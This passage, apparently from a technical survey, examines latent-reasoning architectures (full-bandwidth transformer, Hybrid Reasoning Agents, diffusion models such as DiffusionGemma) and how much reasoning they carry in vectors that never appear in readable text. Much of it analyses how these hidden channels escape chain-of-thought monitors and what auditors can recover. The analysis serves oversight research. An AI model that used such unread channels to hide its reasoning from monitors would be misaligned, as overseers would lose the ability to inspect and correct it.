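Coconut and CODI stop writing while they think. The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues developed at Microsoft, writes a token at every step and feeds back the hidden state as well. It combines the two with a gate. Write h for the top hidden state at the previous position and e for the embedding of the token the model has just drawn from it. The next input is

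u = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e),

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1.

Suppose W_H h is (2, −1) and W_G e is (2.2, −1.4). The gates are then about 0.9 and 0.2, and the input is (1.8, −0.2). If the model had drawn a different token, with gates of 0.5 and 0.5, the same hidden state would have given (1, −0.5). The token can only scale each coordinate of the hidden state, so the content comes from the hidden state. Wang and colleagues chose this form because they feared that the model would learn to ignore the hidden state if they simply added the two vectors. In a smaller experiment, plain addition worked about as well, and there was no sign that the model ignored the hidden state.

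Training is the hard part. An ordinary transformer trains on all positions of a text at once, because the software already knows every token. With feedback, the input at each position depends on the finished hidden state at the one before, which would force the model to go through the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues get round this by running the whole text through the model several times. The first pass is an ordinary one. Each later pass takes the hidden states from the pass before, shifts them one position to the right and fuses them with the tokens:

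h_t^(k) = f(e_t ⊗ h_{t−1}^(k−1)).

Here k is the pass number, t the position, f the stack of layers acting on this input and everything before it, and ⊗ the gated combination above. In "the cat sat", the second pass fuses *sat* with the first-pass state at *cat*. The third pass fuses *sat* with the second-pass state at *cat*, which already contains the first-pass state at *the*. Training on k passes therefore covers k − 1 steps of feedback. The model learns from its prediction errors in every pass, and gradients flow from later passes into the hidden states of earlier ones.

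Extra passes slow training. A training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. So the first 75% of training is ordinary, and feedback is added only in the last quarter. In a run on 200 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues first used two passes for that whole quarter. The result was unstable, and prediction errors grew when they applied the feedback more times than in training. When they used three passes for 3% of the batches and two passes for 22%, the errors stayed flat, even after 1,000 rounds of feedback. They don't know why three passes are enough. But the same proportions failed in a run on 400 billion tokens. Using three passes for the whole last quarter fixed the problem, as did using four passes in the last 3%.

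All the main models had 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues say these models match or approach ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. After instruction tuning, the most heavily trained version compared with ordinary transformers as follows.

| Test | Full-bandwidth, 400B tokens | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.7% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
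| MATH-500 | 49.0% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (coding, three attempts) | 46.4% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (coding, three attempts) | 41.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

With its extra passes, this run used about as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens. The method therefore saves training text more than it saves computation. The feedback slowed generation by only 2.3%.

Auditors can learn more from comparing the same trained model with the feedback on and off. The 400-billion-token model scored 68.1% on GSM8K and 45.4% on MATH-500 with the feedback off, and 70.7% and 49.0% with it on. The MATH-500 gain is modest, at 18 problems out of 500, but it suggests that the model uses the vector in normal operation.

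The feedback also shortened some of the model's reasoning. Asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, one version without feedback worked through a long division for more than 300 tokens. The model with feedback wrote 137/500 = 0.274 and answered. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hidden state now carries intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to write down, but the missing text could equally have been padding. The effect faded after instruction tuning and when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that examples written by ordinary models teach the model with feedback to write out every step again. If that is right, reinforcement learning on the model's own shorter answers could bring the effect back, and less of the reasoning would appear in the text.

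### A fluent transcript beside an unread vector

Coconut produces no words between its two markers, so a person reading its output can see that something is missing. The full-bandwidth transformer samples an ordinary token at every step, so its transcript looks like any other model's, and a monitor built for written reasoning would run on it unchanged. But at each step the model also feeds a hidden state of 1,536 numbers back into its first layer. The token is drawn from that same hidden state and can convey at most 16.6 bits about it, because there are only 100,352 possible tokens.

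Wang and colleagues tested what information those numbers provide to the bottom layer. They gave the model short texts that set a value near the beginning, followed by lines of irrelevant operations and a final colon. Then they trained a linear classifier to recover the value from the bottom layer's input at the colon. Ordinarily that input is just the embedding of a colon, so the classifier could only guess. With the hidden state fused in, it was right 100% of the time on one task and 99.6% on another, where it had to tell whether two counters matched. The bottom layer therefore receives a summary of the earlier text that isn't written out in any token. They caution that the model may still not use it.

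An auditor with the weights can recover the hidden states afterwards by running the saved text through the model one token at a time, because the model adds no noise to them when it generates. The multi-pass method gives a faster approximation. In a test on four answers, three passes rebuilt the cached keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the most likely next token matched the original at 99.88% of positions. A company that keeps the text and the exact weights therefore preserves the evidence, even if it doesn't store the hidden states. The auditor still has to work out what the vectors mean. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes written reasoning harder to monitor, and propose monitors that read the hidden states directly.

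Several other designs from 2026 feed a late-middle layer's state back into an early-middle layer at the next token, so an auditor who inspects only the model's input would miss this channel. Looped transformers instead repeat their layers within a single step.

### Vectors built from a learned vocabulary

*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between feeding back soft tokens and feeding back raw hidden states. Its method, Soft Latent Thinking, builds on SofT-GRPO, which adds Gumbel noise to token probabilities. During reasoning, it replaces the output head, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a smaller projector. The projector scores a set of learned vectors, adds Gumbel noise, and feeds back their weighted average. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scores 12,288 vectors instead of about 150,000 tokens.

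In effect, the model mixes words from a private vocabulary. Each learned vector starts as a copy of a common token's embedding, but training can move it anywhere. A log of the mixing weights would therefore be readable at first but might become less so during training. An auditor could check this by measuring how far each vector has moved from its starting embedding. Reasoning ends when the mixed vector points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the end-of-thinking token, rather than when the model outputs that token.

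The projector makes attempts more varied but individually less reliable, so the gain depends on how many attempts the model gets. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@32 was 86.2%, against 85.2% for SofT-GRPO. Its first-attempt accuracy was 57.3%, against 61.4% for SofT-GRPO, and slightly below the model's 58.1% with ordinary text before any training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama also had a higher pass@32 and a lower first-attempt score.

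Other methods combine hidden states with the model's predictions over the vocabulary. Latent Thoughts Tuning fuses the two into one vector. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also describes reasoning with hidden states from earlier steps, but according to Wang and colleagues, its method uses the hidden state only to compute a weighted mixture of token embeddings, which it passes on with the sampled token. This makes it closer to a soft token accompanied by text. Since developers call all of these methods "latent", an auditor has to read the code that builds the next input to see what is fed back.

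### Hybrid Reasoning Agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and tools need text. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, let one model switch between writing and continuous thoughts as it works. The model writes a special token to enter latent mode. From then on, each new input is

h + W₂ σ(W₁ h),

the last hidden state plus a learned correction, where σ is here a different simple nonlinear function. The correction matters a great deal. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% on MATH-500 with it and 71.4% when the raw hidden state went straight back in. Latent mode ends when the token embedding closest in direction to the new input is that of the exit marker. The key-value cache keeps the thoughts available to later turns, including those after a tool has replied.

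The training differs from Coconut's in a way that helps auditors. Zou and colleagues start with written reasoning and mark some passages as latent. They then train the correction so that each thought is close to the embedding of the token it replaces. Next, much like the full-bandwidth transformer, the model makes one pass over the text to produce its own thoughts and a second pass with those thoughts as inputs. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the correction stays fixed and the software replays the recorded thoughts unchanged, so no gradient can reshape a thought through its effect on later steps.

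Because the thoughts stay close to token embeddings, anyone with the model can replace each one with its nearest token and read the result. To test how much this translation loses, Zou and colleagues fed the nearest token's embedding back into the model in place of each thought. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 88.2% to 87.2%, and from 84.6% to 82.6% in an 8-billion-parameter model. Both drops are smaller than the average margin of error for the mathematics tests, about 3.8 points. Putting in thoughts from a different problem cut the larger model's accuracy to 48.6%, which shows that the model does need the thoughts. On this test, the thoughts behave much like text that the model doesn't print. This is encouraging for legibility, but a sequence of tokens can preserve accuracy without making sense to a human reader.

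At 14 billion parameters, the hybrid model scored 88.2% on MATH-500, barely above the 87.4% of a model trained on text with GRPO. Its lead was much larger on GAIA, a test of research tasks that need tools, where it scored 52.4% against 36.9%. Coconut's early results on GPT-2 were promising, but it has not done as well on larger models. In the same study, Coconut scored 61.2% on MATH-500 using the same 14-billion-parameter base, while plain training on written solutions gave 83.8%.

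Zou and colleagues also tested whether the remaining text is enough for a monitor. On mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter hybrid wrote 284 tokens per problem and took 183 latent steps, while the text-only agent wrote 497 tokens. Monitors that saw only the text predicted whether the final answer was right. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen wrong one. A weak monitor scored 0.860 on the hybrid and 0.818 on the text-only agent, while a strong monitor scored 0.989 and 0.990. However, a strong monitor can solve many of the problems itself, and detecting a wrong answer in mathematics is different from detecting a bad intention.

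The paper also presents hidden reasoning as a commercial advantage. Companies that sell access to a model often hide its chain of thought to stop competitors from copying it, and continuous thoughts produce no text that could leak. The developer can still translate them, but outside auditors would need the developer to give them the correction and the recorded thoughts.

| Design | What goes back in | Text alongside? | Do gradients flow through the vector? | Largest scale | Gain |
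|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | last hidden state | no, until the thoughts end | yes, along the whole chain | 14B parameters | GPT-2 on GSM8K: 34.1%, against 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with none |
| CODI | hidden state after a small network | no, until the thoughts end | yes, across six thoughts | 4B parameters | GPT-2 on GSM8K: 43.7%, against 44.1% with written steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | top hidden state, gated by the sampled token | yes, at every step | yes, between training passes | 1B parameters, 400B tokens | similar to about 1.5 times the training tokens |
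| Soft Latent Thinking | noisy mixture of learned vectors | no, until the answer | no, training replays stored vectors | 3B parameters | higher pass@32 than SofT-GRPO, lower first-attempt accuracy |
| Hybrid Reasoning Agents | hidden state plus a learned correction | in alternating stretches | not in reinforcement learning | 14B parameters | GAIA: 52.4%, against 36.9% for a text agent |

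## What diffusion language models carry between denoising steps

The models described so far write from left to right, and those that feed back vectors do so one at a time. A diffusion language model processes a whole block of text at once, in repeated passes. If it carries vectors between passes, it can carry one for every position in the block.

### Filling in a block of masks

Diffusion models first succeeded with images. During training, software adds noise to a picture until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process a little at a time. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into a new picture. Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used solution, which is to replace tokens with a special mask token. The software picks a masking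 rate between 0 and 1, hides that share of the tokens in a real text, and trains the network to predict them.

To generate text, the model starts with a fully masked block. In one pass, it predicts a probability distribution over tokens for every position. Attention runs in both directions, so position 3 can draw on position 40 and vice versa. The sampler, the software that turns predictions into tokens, then chooses final tokens for a few positions, usually those where the model is most certain. It leaves the rest masked and runs the network again. Each pass is a denoising step. When no masks remain, the model moves on to the next block.

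Diffusion language models are fast because they commit several tokens per step, but this also causes errors. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, give the example of a prompt whose answer is either *Harry Potter* or *Star Wars*, with two masks to fill. Suppose the model correctly gives each answer a probability of one half. Then *Harry* and *Star* are equally likely at the first position, as are *Potter* and *Wars* at the second. If the sampler draws both words independently, it produces *Harry Wars* or *Star Potter* half the time. Committing one word first prevents this, because the next prediction takes that word into account, but the model then needs a full pass for every token.

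### Plain masked diffusion discards most of its predictions

Suppose the vocabulary is again *left*, *right* and *wait*, and three positions are still masked. The model gives *left* a probability of 0.98 at the first position, so the sampler commits it. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at the second position, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at the third. None of these is high enough to commit a token, so both positions stay masked. At the next step, the input at both positions is the same mask embedding as before, so the model's preferences for *left* at the second and *wait* at the third are lost.

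Another pass over the same block would reproduce these predictions, but the model would have to recompute them from scratch.

This waste helps an overseer, because only tokens pass between steps. The exception is software that speeds up generation by reusing old computation. dLLM-Cache, for example, stores keys and values for the response as well as the prompt, so vectors from earlier steps can reach later ones even though the model itself has no feedback.

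### From self-conditioning to soft masking

The first fix came from continuous diffusion. *Analog Bits* (Chen, Zhang and Hinton, 2022) represents each token or pixel value as a string of bits and treats the bits as real numbers, so that it can add noise to them. Ordinarily, the network estimates the clean data x̃₀ from the noisy state x_t and the time t at each step, and the sampler uses the estimate to adjust x_t slightly, then discards the estimate. *Analog Bits* gives the network its previous estimate as an extra input, changing f(x_t, t) to f(x_t, x̃₀, t). This technique, called self-conditioning, improved the generated images.

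A single training example has no previous denoising step to supply the estimate x̃₀. About half the time, x̃₀ is set to zero, so the network learns to work without it. Otherwise, the network runs once with x̃₀ set to zero to produce an estimate, then runs again with that estimate as input. Only the second run receives gradients, which keeps the extra training time below about 25%. As a result, training never directly rewards the first run for putting information in the estimate that helps the second run.

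Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, brought the idea to masked models. When a position stays masked, its next input is

(1 − λ)m + λ Σ π_i e_i,

where m is the mask embedding and the sum is a soft token made from the k most probable tokens, with their probabilities π_i rescaled to add up to 1. The weight λ depends on the entropy H of the prediction:

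λ = ω_s σ(ω_a(−H − ω_b)).

The function σ maps its input to between 0 and 1. The model learns the three numbers ω, which set the maximum weight, how sharply the weight rises with certainty, and where the rise occurs. Committed positions receive their ordinary embeddings.

With the earlier embeddings, (1, 0) for *left* and (0, 1) for *right*, the top-2 mixture for probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 was (0.67, 0.33). If the mask embedding is (0, −1) and λ is 0.6, the next input is 0.4 × (0, −1) + 0.6 × (0.67, 0.33) = (0.4, −0.2). Plain masked diffusion would use (0, −1) again.

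Hersche and colleagues trained an existing 169-million-parameter model for another 100,000 steps. Its perplexity on real text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, fell from 23.14 to 21.63 with soft masking and to 22.88 with the same number of ordinary training steps. This comparison favours soft masking, which runs the network twice for each prediction. A fairer comparison used models trained from scratch, with the number of passes equalised in both training and generation. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text, then rose from 0.034 to 0.596 with soft masking.

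The gains on coding were largest when the model had few steps. With one step per four tokens, the HumanEval score of Dream-7B, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 19.0% to 24.8%. With one step per token, it fell from 59.5% to 57.8%. The best setting for coding was k = 1, which blends the mask with only the most likely token. The resulting vector carries one token and a confidence level, so a log could record it completely. Much of the benefit on these tasks evidently doesn't depend on holding several candidates at once.

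### Latent Refinement Decoding

*Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) uses a similar blend without any training. In the first phase, the sampler commits no tokens. Every masked position carries a mixture of the mask and its most likely tokens, and the model updates all the positions together until its predictions hardly change between steps or it reaches 20 steps. In the second phase, the sampler commits the most certain position at each step while the others keep their mixtures. On the base version of Dream-7B, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 56.9% on HumanEval and from 75.3% to 78.2% on GSM8K.

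The controls show that the content of the mixtures matters. The instruction-tuned Dream scored 56.1% on HumanEval without feedback and 60.9% with it. Replacing the mixtures with random noise of about the same size lowered the score to 49.2% or less. The feedback also has to leave some of the mask embedding in place, because the models collapse when a confident prediction can replace it entirely. The large speedups, up to 10.6 times, come mainly from stopping early. With early stopping turned off in the second phase, the method was only 1.06 to 1.09 times as fast as ordinary decoding.

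During the first phase, someone reading the block would see only masks while the model works out an answer in vectors. But this phase is usually short. On HumanEval, 68.9% of examples had settled by the second step and more than 85% by the third.

### DiffusionGemma, step by step

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model with built-in feedback. DiffusionGemma has open weights and 25.2 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3.8 billion for each token. Its developers made it by retraining Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right model, and it produces about 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100 chip.

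DiffusionGemma has no mask token and instead uses ordinary tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000, as noise. It works on a block of 256 positions called the canvas. Before the first step, the model reads the prompt and caches the keys and values, and the sampler fills the canvas with random tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two things that then pass from step to step, the canvas and a matrix S. Each row of S is the self-conditioning vector for one position, and all rows start as zeros.

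1. A gated MLP, a small feed-forward network in which some numbers scale others, transforms S. The model adds the result to the embeddings of the canvas tokens.
2. The sum goes through the transformer. Attention runs in both directions across the canvas, and every position can also attend to the cached prompt. The output is a logit for every vocabulary token at every position.
3. The sampler divides the logits by a temperature, which would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 over 48 steps. Lower temperatures favour the leading token. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07 at a temperature of 0.8, and 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01 at 0.4.
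4. The software computes the next S as softmax(logits/temperature) × W_E, where W_E is the table of token embeddings. Each row of S is therefore a soft token over the whole vocabulary.
5. The sampler draws a candidate token for every position from the same probabilities, and decides which candidates to accept.
6. It fills every other position with a new random token.

The acceptance rule in step 5 limits how much the accepted tokens can conflict. The sampler sorts the positions by entropy, from lowest to highest, and accepts them in order as long as the entropies of those already accepted total no more than 0.1. Suppose five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.90. The first three total 0.08, so the sampler also accepts the fourth. That brings the total to 0.38, so it rejects the fifth. If nearly all the accepted positions are almost certain, drawing their tokens independently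 does little harm, because the tokens can hardly depend on one another.

The process stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely token at every position hasn't changed since the previous step. It can run for up to 48 steps but usually takes 12 to 16. The temperature is still about 0.7 at that point, so it never gets near 0.4 for a typical canvas. The final text is the most likely token at each position.

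### What the canvas leaves out

At each position the sampler rejects, the new token is chosen at random. If the model gave *left* and *right* similar probabilities, the canvas might now hold *marzipan*, and only S would carry information about the last prediction there. The canvas doesn't mark which tokens the sampler accepted, so a person reading an early canvas would see a few of the model's guesses scattered among random words.

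The sampler draws and sorts again at every step, and can also replace a token it accepted earlier. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. By the fourth step its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas and changed the answer to 8, which is correct.

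Some of this intermediate work never reaches the final text. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence like Fibonacci's but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it. In this case a reader could have seen the missing digit only in the model's leading predictions at the intermediate steps.

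An auditor therefore can't rebuild S from the answer alone. With the full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds its top hidden state back alongside each sampled token, an auditor can rebuild those states from the saved text and the weights. In DiffusionGemma, each S depends on the canvas that went into the step, including random tokens that the final text doesn't record. Saving every canvas would solve this, but it would mean storing about 3,000 tokens for each 256-token block that takes 12 steps. Saving the random seed would take less space, but the auditor would have to rerun the generation exactly.

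When an answer is longer than one canvas, the model reads the finished tokens left to right and adds their keys and values to the cache. It then starts a new random canvas and resets S to zero. Only text passes from one canvas to the next, so a long chain of reasoning has to go through readable tokens at least every 256 positions.

### When feedback helps

Two papers from 2026 argue that the usual way of blending the mask with the predicted tokens doesn't suit the geometry of the embeddings. In *Lost in Interpolation*, Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that the token embeddings in a 169-million-parameter masked model all have about the same length, so they lie near the surface of a sphere. The mask embedding and the average of the leading predictions point in directions about 73° apart. Soft masking mixes them along a straight line through the inside of the sphere. For two vectors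 of equal length at that angle, the midpoint is about 20% shorter than either. Moving along the surface instead keeps the length constant.

Nigam and colleagues trained the model for 7,000 further steps with each method. The straight blend ended at a perplexity of 24.32 and the curved one at 24.24, both slightly worse than the 24.20 of a model without feedback. The model also learned to reduce the feedback's average weight, from about 0.13 to 0.03 with the straight blend and 0.056 with the curved one. The feedback still improved the model's generated text. A separate model scored text generated in 256 steps at a perplexity of 66.2 without feedback, 62.5 with the straight blend and 53.7 with the curved one.

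The straight blend therefore doesn't fail outright, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Predictive Feedback Fails in Diffusion Language Models*. Hersche and colleagues also got a much better result from it with a model of the same size. In their run, the maximum weight rose from near 0 to near 1. They trained for 100,000 steps rather than 7,000, which may explain the difference. A model that seems to make little use of its feedback early in training could come to rely on it later.

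Kawamura and colleagues tested both blends on four models without any training. The benefit was clearest for Dream-7B on HumanEval:

| Tokens committed per step | No feedback | Straight blend | Curved blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.68% | 46.34% | 50.61% |
| 4 | 17.68% | 23.78% | 32.32% |
| 8 | 3.05% | 8.54% | 14.02% |

Feedback recovers only part of what the model loses by committing many tokens at once, and it doesn't always help. LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 36.77% on GSM8K at eight tokens per step both with no feedback and with the curved blend.

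DiffusionGemma avoids this choice between a straight and a curved path. It passes its feedback through a trained network, which can learn whatever direction and length work best, and then adds the result to a token embedding.

### Mixtures favour what the candidates agree on

The usual explanation for these gains is that a soft token preserves the model's uncertainty. If that were all it did, the next prediction should be a weighted average of what the model would predict after each candidate token. Soft Thinking tries to approximate this average. Kawamura and colleagues compared it with a multiplicative average, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

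The two averages differ when the candidates give a word different probabilities. Suppose a soft token is an equal mixture of two candidates. One word has a probability of 0.50 after the first candidate and 0.02 after the second, while another word has 0.25 after both. The ordinary average gives 0.26 and 0.25. The multiplicative average, before rescaling, gives 0.10 and 0.25, because a very low probability after either candidate sharply lowers the result.

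On 70 short prompts with two to four masks, all four models behaved more like the multiplicative average than the ordinary one. The divergence of LLaDA's predictions, where zero means identical, was 0.041 from the multiplicative average and 0.210 from the ordinary one. This would explain how feedback steers a model away from *Harry Wars*, because at each position the mixture suppresses words that fit only some of the candidates elsewhere. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of masks, so the prompts were toy examples and the evidence for longer texts is indirect.

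Because of this result, an auditor who wants to know what a soft token does in these models has to test the mixture itself. Feeding in each candidate separately and averaging the effects gives the wrong answer, even when the list of candidates and weights is complete.

### Every path between two denoising steps

Picture DiffusionGemma's fifth step on the left and its sixth on the right, with arrows running between them.

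- Accepted tokens run from the canvas to the bottom layer of the next step. Readable.
- Random tokens run along the same route from the rejected positions. Readable, but they say nothing about the prediction they replaced.
- The 256 rows of S run through the gated MLP to the bottom layer. Not readable as they stand. A log of the probabilities describes each row exactly, but has about 262,000 entries per position. Engels and colleagues found that a few tokens per row are enough to preserve performance.
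- The most likely token at each position goes to the sampler, which compares it with the next prediction to decide whether to stop. Readable.
- The step number sets the next temperature. Readable, and the same for every prompt.

A cache of keys and values for the prompt and any finished canvases sits above both steps, with an arrow down to each. Its vectors aren't readable, but anyone with the weights can recompute them from the text, and no denoising step writes to the cache. No arrow carries hidden states from inside the layers or keys and values for the current canvas.

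The drawing is different for other diffusion models. Plain masked diffusion has no S, and soft masking has vectors only at positions that are still masked. Kuleshov and colleagues group self-conditioning with "loopholing" and describe both as ways to pass on information from the network's hidden states. If a design passed the hidden states directly, its arrow would skip the softmax and the embedding table, and no list of token probabilities would describe the information passed.

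## How much one vector could carry and how much a model can read from it

The size of a vector limits how much information it can carry from one step to the next, and that limit looks far higher than a token's. A popular argument for this comes from AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, and the essay *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* repeats it. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors.) A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, about as much as a single 16-bit number can store. A model's internal vectors contain thousands of such numbers, so feeding them back into the model could transmit "over 1,000 times more information".

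The storage arithmetic is correct, but other ways of calculating the upper limit give results up to 2,000 times smaller for the same vector.

### Four ceilings

Take a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

**One token** is one of 131,072 = 2¹⁷ choices, so it carries at most 17 bits. It reaches this maximum only when all tokens are equally likely. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* that the grammar and meaning of real text keep it well below the maximum.

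**Storage.** At 16 bits per number, the vector takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, 3,855 times as many as the token. This counts every possible pattern of bits, including many that a model would never produce. In bfloat16, for example, each number has one sign bit, seven bits for its digits and eight for an exponent that gives its rough size. If the numbers in a vector follow a bell curve, a few exponents cover nearly all of them, so the exponent holds only about 2.5 bits of information. That leaves about 10.5 bits per number, or 43,000 bits for the vector.

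**A mixture of eight tokens.** If a soft token keeps only eight tokens, it is enough to record which eight they are and how much weight each one has. The order doesn't matter, so the number of possible sets is about 131,072⁸ divided by 8! = 40,320. In bits, this is

8 × 17 − log₂ 40,320 = 136 − 15.3 ≈ 121.

The weights also carry information. If the software rounds each weight to a multiple of 1/256, there are about 1.3 × 10¹³ ways to divide the total among eight tokens, which adds another 44 bits. The mixture then carries at most about 164 bits, slightly less than ten ordinary tokens carry. Even with 16 bits for each of the seven weights that can vary freely (the eighth is whatever remains), the mixture carries only 233 bits.

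**Noise.** Random noise blurs nearby values together, so fine differences between vectors no longer convey anything. Shannon's 1948 paper gives the limit for Gaussian noise. For a vector of d numbers, it is

(d/2) log₂(1 + SNR),

where the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the average square of the signal divided by the average square of the noise. Roughly speaking, the noisy number varies over a range proportional to √(signal + noise), and the noise smears each value over a range proportional to √noise. A receiver can therefore tell about √(1 + SNR) levels apart, and the logarithm of that is the number of bits.

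With 4,096 numbers and an SNR of 1, the limit is 2,048 × log₂ 2 = 2,048 bits. At an SNR of 0.01, it is 2,048 × 0.0144, or about 29 bits. The limit matches the 65,536 bits of storage only if the noise's amplitude is about 65,000 times smaller than the signal's. Once the noise's amplitude is about 13 times the signal's, a vector carries no more than a single token.

Butt and colleagues trained soft tokens with noise about a third as large as the embeddings. If that ratio holds for each number in the vector, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 9 and each number can carry at most about 1.7 bits, roughly a tenth of the bits used to store it.

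Chen, Leong and colleagues combine these cases in one expression for a chain of continuous thoughts, T × g × d × B_eff. T is the number of reasoning steps, g the number of vectors per step, d the size of each vector, and B_eff the number of bits each coordinate carries reliably. The first three are easy to look up, but B_eff is hard to estimate because it could be 16 or a small fraction of 1.

### A whole DiffusionGemma canvas

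Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma* documentation gives the vocabulary as 262,144 tokens, which is 2¹⁸, so each token carries at most 18 bits. The size of the vectors follows from the embedding table, which has 740 million parameters according to Google DeepMind. Dividing by 262,144 gives about 2,820 numbers per token. The exact figure is probably 2,816, which is a multiple of 256, as such dimensions often are. (The documentation lists a default of 2,304, but a table of that width would have only 604 million parameters.)

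At 16 bits per number, one self-conditioning vector takes up 2,816 × 16 = 45,056 bits. The canvas has 256 of them, so the matrix S that passes between denoising steps takes up 11,534,336 bits, or about 1.4 megabytes.

| Ceiling, in bits | Example vector | DiffusionGemma, one position | DiffusionGemma, whole canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per position | 17 | 18 | 4,608 |
| Gaussian noise, SNR of 0.01 | 29 | 20 | 5,170 |
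| Eight tokens with weights in steps of 1/256 | 164 | 172 | 44,100 |
| Gaussian noise, SNR of 1 | 2,048 | 1,408 | 360,448 |
| Storage at 16 bits | 65,536 | 45,056 | 11,534,336 |

A canvas that takes 12 steps passes S on eleven times, which brings the storage total to about 127 million bits.

The canvas can't fill that storage with new information in Shannon's sense. The model computes the first S from the prompt, the weights and the initial canvas of random tokens. Someone with the prompt and weights lacks only those tokens, which amount to 4,608 bits. Each later step adds another canvas of at most 4,608 bits, so the last of the eleven matrices contains at most 11 × 4,608 = 50,688 bits that the prompt and weights don't determine. This doesn't limit what a monitor could learn from S, because a monitor that hasn't done the model's computation could also learn from its results.

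### A confident softmax leaves little room

The storage ceiling also ignores where the vector comes from. A language model often gives nearly all the weight in a soft token to one candidate. If token 1 is the leading token, the mixture is

x = e₁ + Σ pᵢ(eᵢ − e₁),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The first term identifies the leading token, as ordinary text would. Any further information is in the sum, and the sum shrinks as the weight on the other tokens does.

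When only two tokens have any weight and the leading one has a probability of 0.5, the vector lies halfway between their embeddings. At a probability of 0.98, it lies only 2% of the way from the leading embedding to the other. This displacement is 25 times smaller, so its square is 625 times smaller. If noise left an SNR of 1 in the first case, the SNR in the second would be 0.0016, and the Gaussian limit for 4,096 numbers would fall from 2,048 bits to less than 5. The 17 bits that identify the leading token would be additional.

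Even without noise, a mixture can carry less information when one token dominates it. If weights come in steps of 1/256 and any number of tokens is allowed, a mixture can carry about 2,670 bits. If the leading token must have at least 251/256 of the weight (98%), that falls to about 95 bits. If it has all the weight, the mixture is a single embedding and carries 17 bits.

In DiffusionGemma, a vector can carry less hidden information as the text takes shape. Engels and colleagues found that the model is often highly confident in one token at late steps. It stops at an average entropy that corresponds to a probability above 99.9% for the leading token, if there is only one alternative. The alternative then moves the vector by less than 0.1% of the distance between the two tokens' embeddings, a difference that bfloat16 rounding would erase in most coordinates. But the entropy is averaged over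 the canvas, so the canvas could meet this condition with one position still undecided between two or three tokens, and in the early steps many positions are undecided.

Training for speed makes the model more confident. Google DeepMind's second training stage rewards good answers and teaches the model to finish in fewer steps, partly by lowering the entropy of its predictions, because a confident model meets the stopping rule sooner. This stage raised the average output from 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20. A developer who wants a faster model of this kind therefore has a commercial reason to reduce how much information the channel can carry.

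None of this is guaranteed. DiffusionGemma passes S through a small trained network before using it, which could learn to amplify faint differences, although it would amplify rounding errors too. Designs that feed back hidden states don't put them through a softmax, so their vectors don't move towards a single embedding when the model is confident.

### Cramming 1,568 tokens into one vector

None of these ceilings accounts for the model that receives the vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can read from a vector by searching directly for vectors that make it reproduce a given text.

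For each text, the researchers trained one vector, the same size as a token embedding, while keeping the model's weights frozen. They put the vector in front of the text, and the model predicted each token from the vector and the tokens before it. An optimiser adjusted the vector to make the correct tokens more probable, for up to 5,000 steps, stopping early if every prediction was right. This took 10 to 20 minutes on a single A100 chip for a large model and a long text. To decompress a text, they gave the model only the vector and had it generate the text.

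The models included Pythia, OPT, OLMo and Llama transformers with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, as well as Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The texts were passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and random words from a list of 100,000. The models may have seen the books in training, but not the fan fiction. At each length, Kuratov and colleagues tried 50 passages and counted the length as readable if the model got more than 99% of tokens right.

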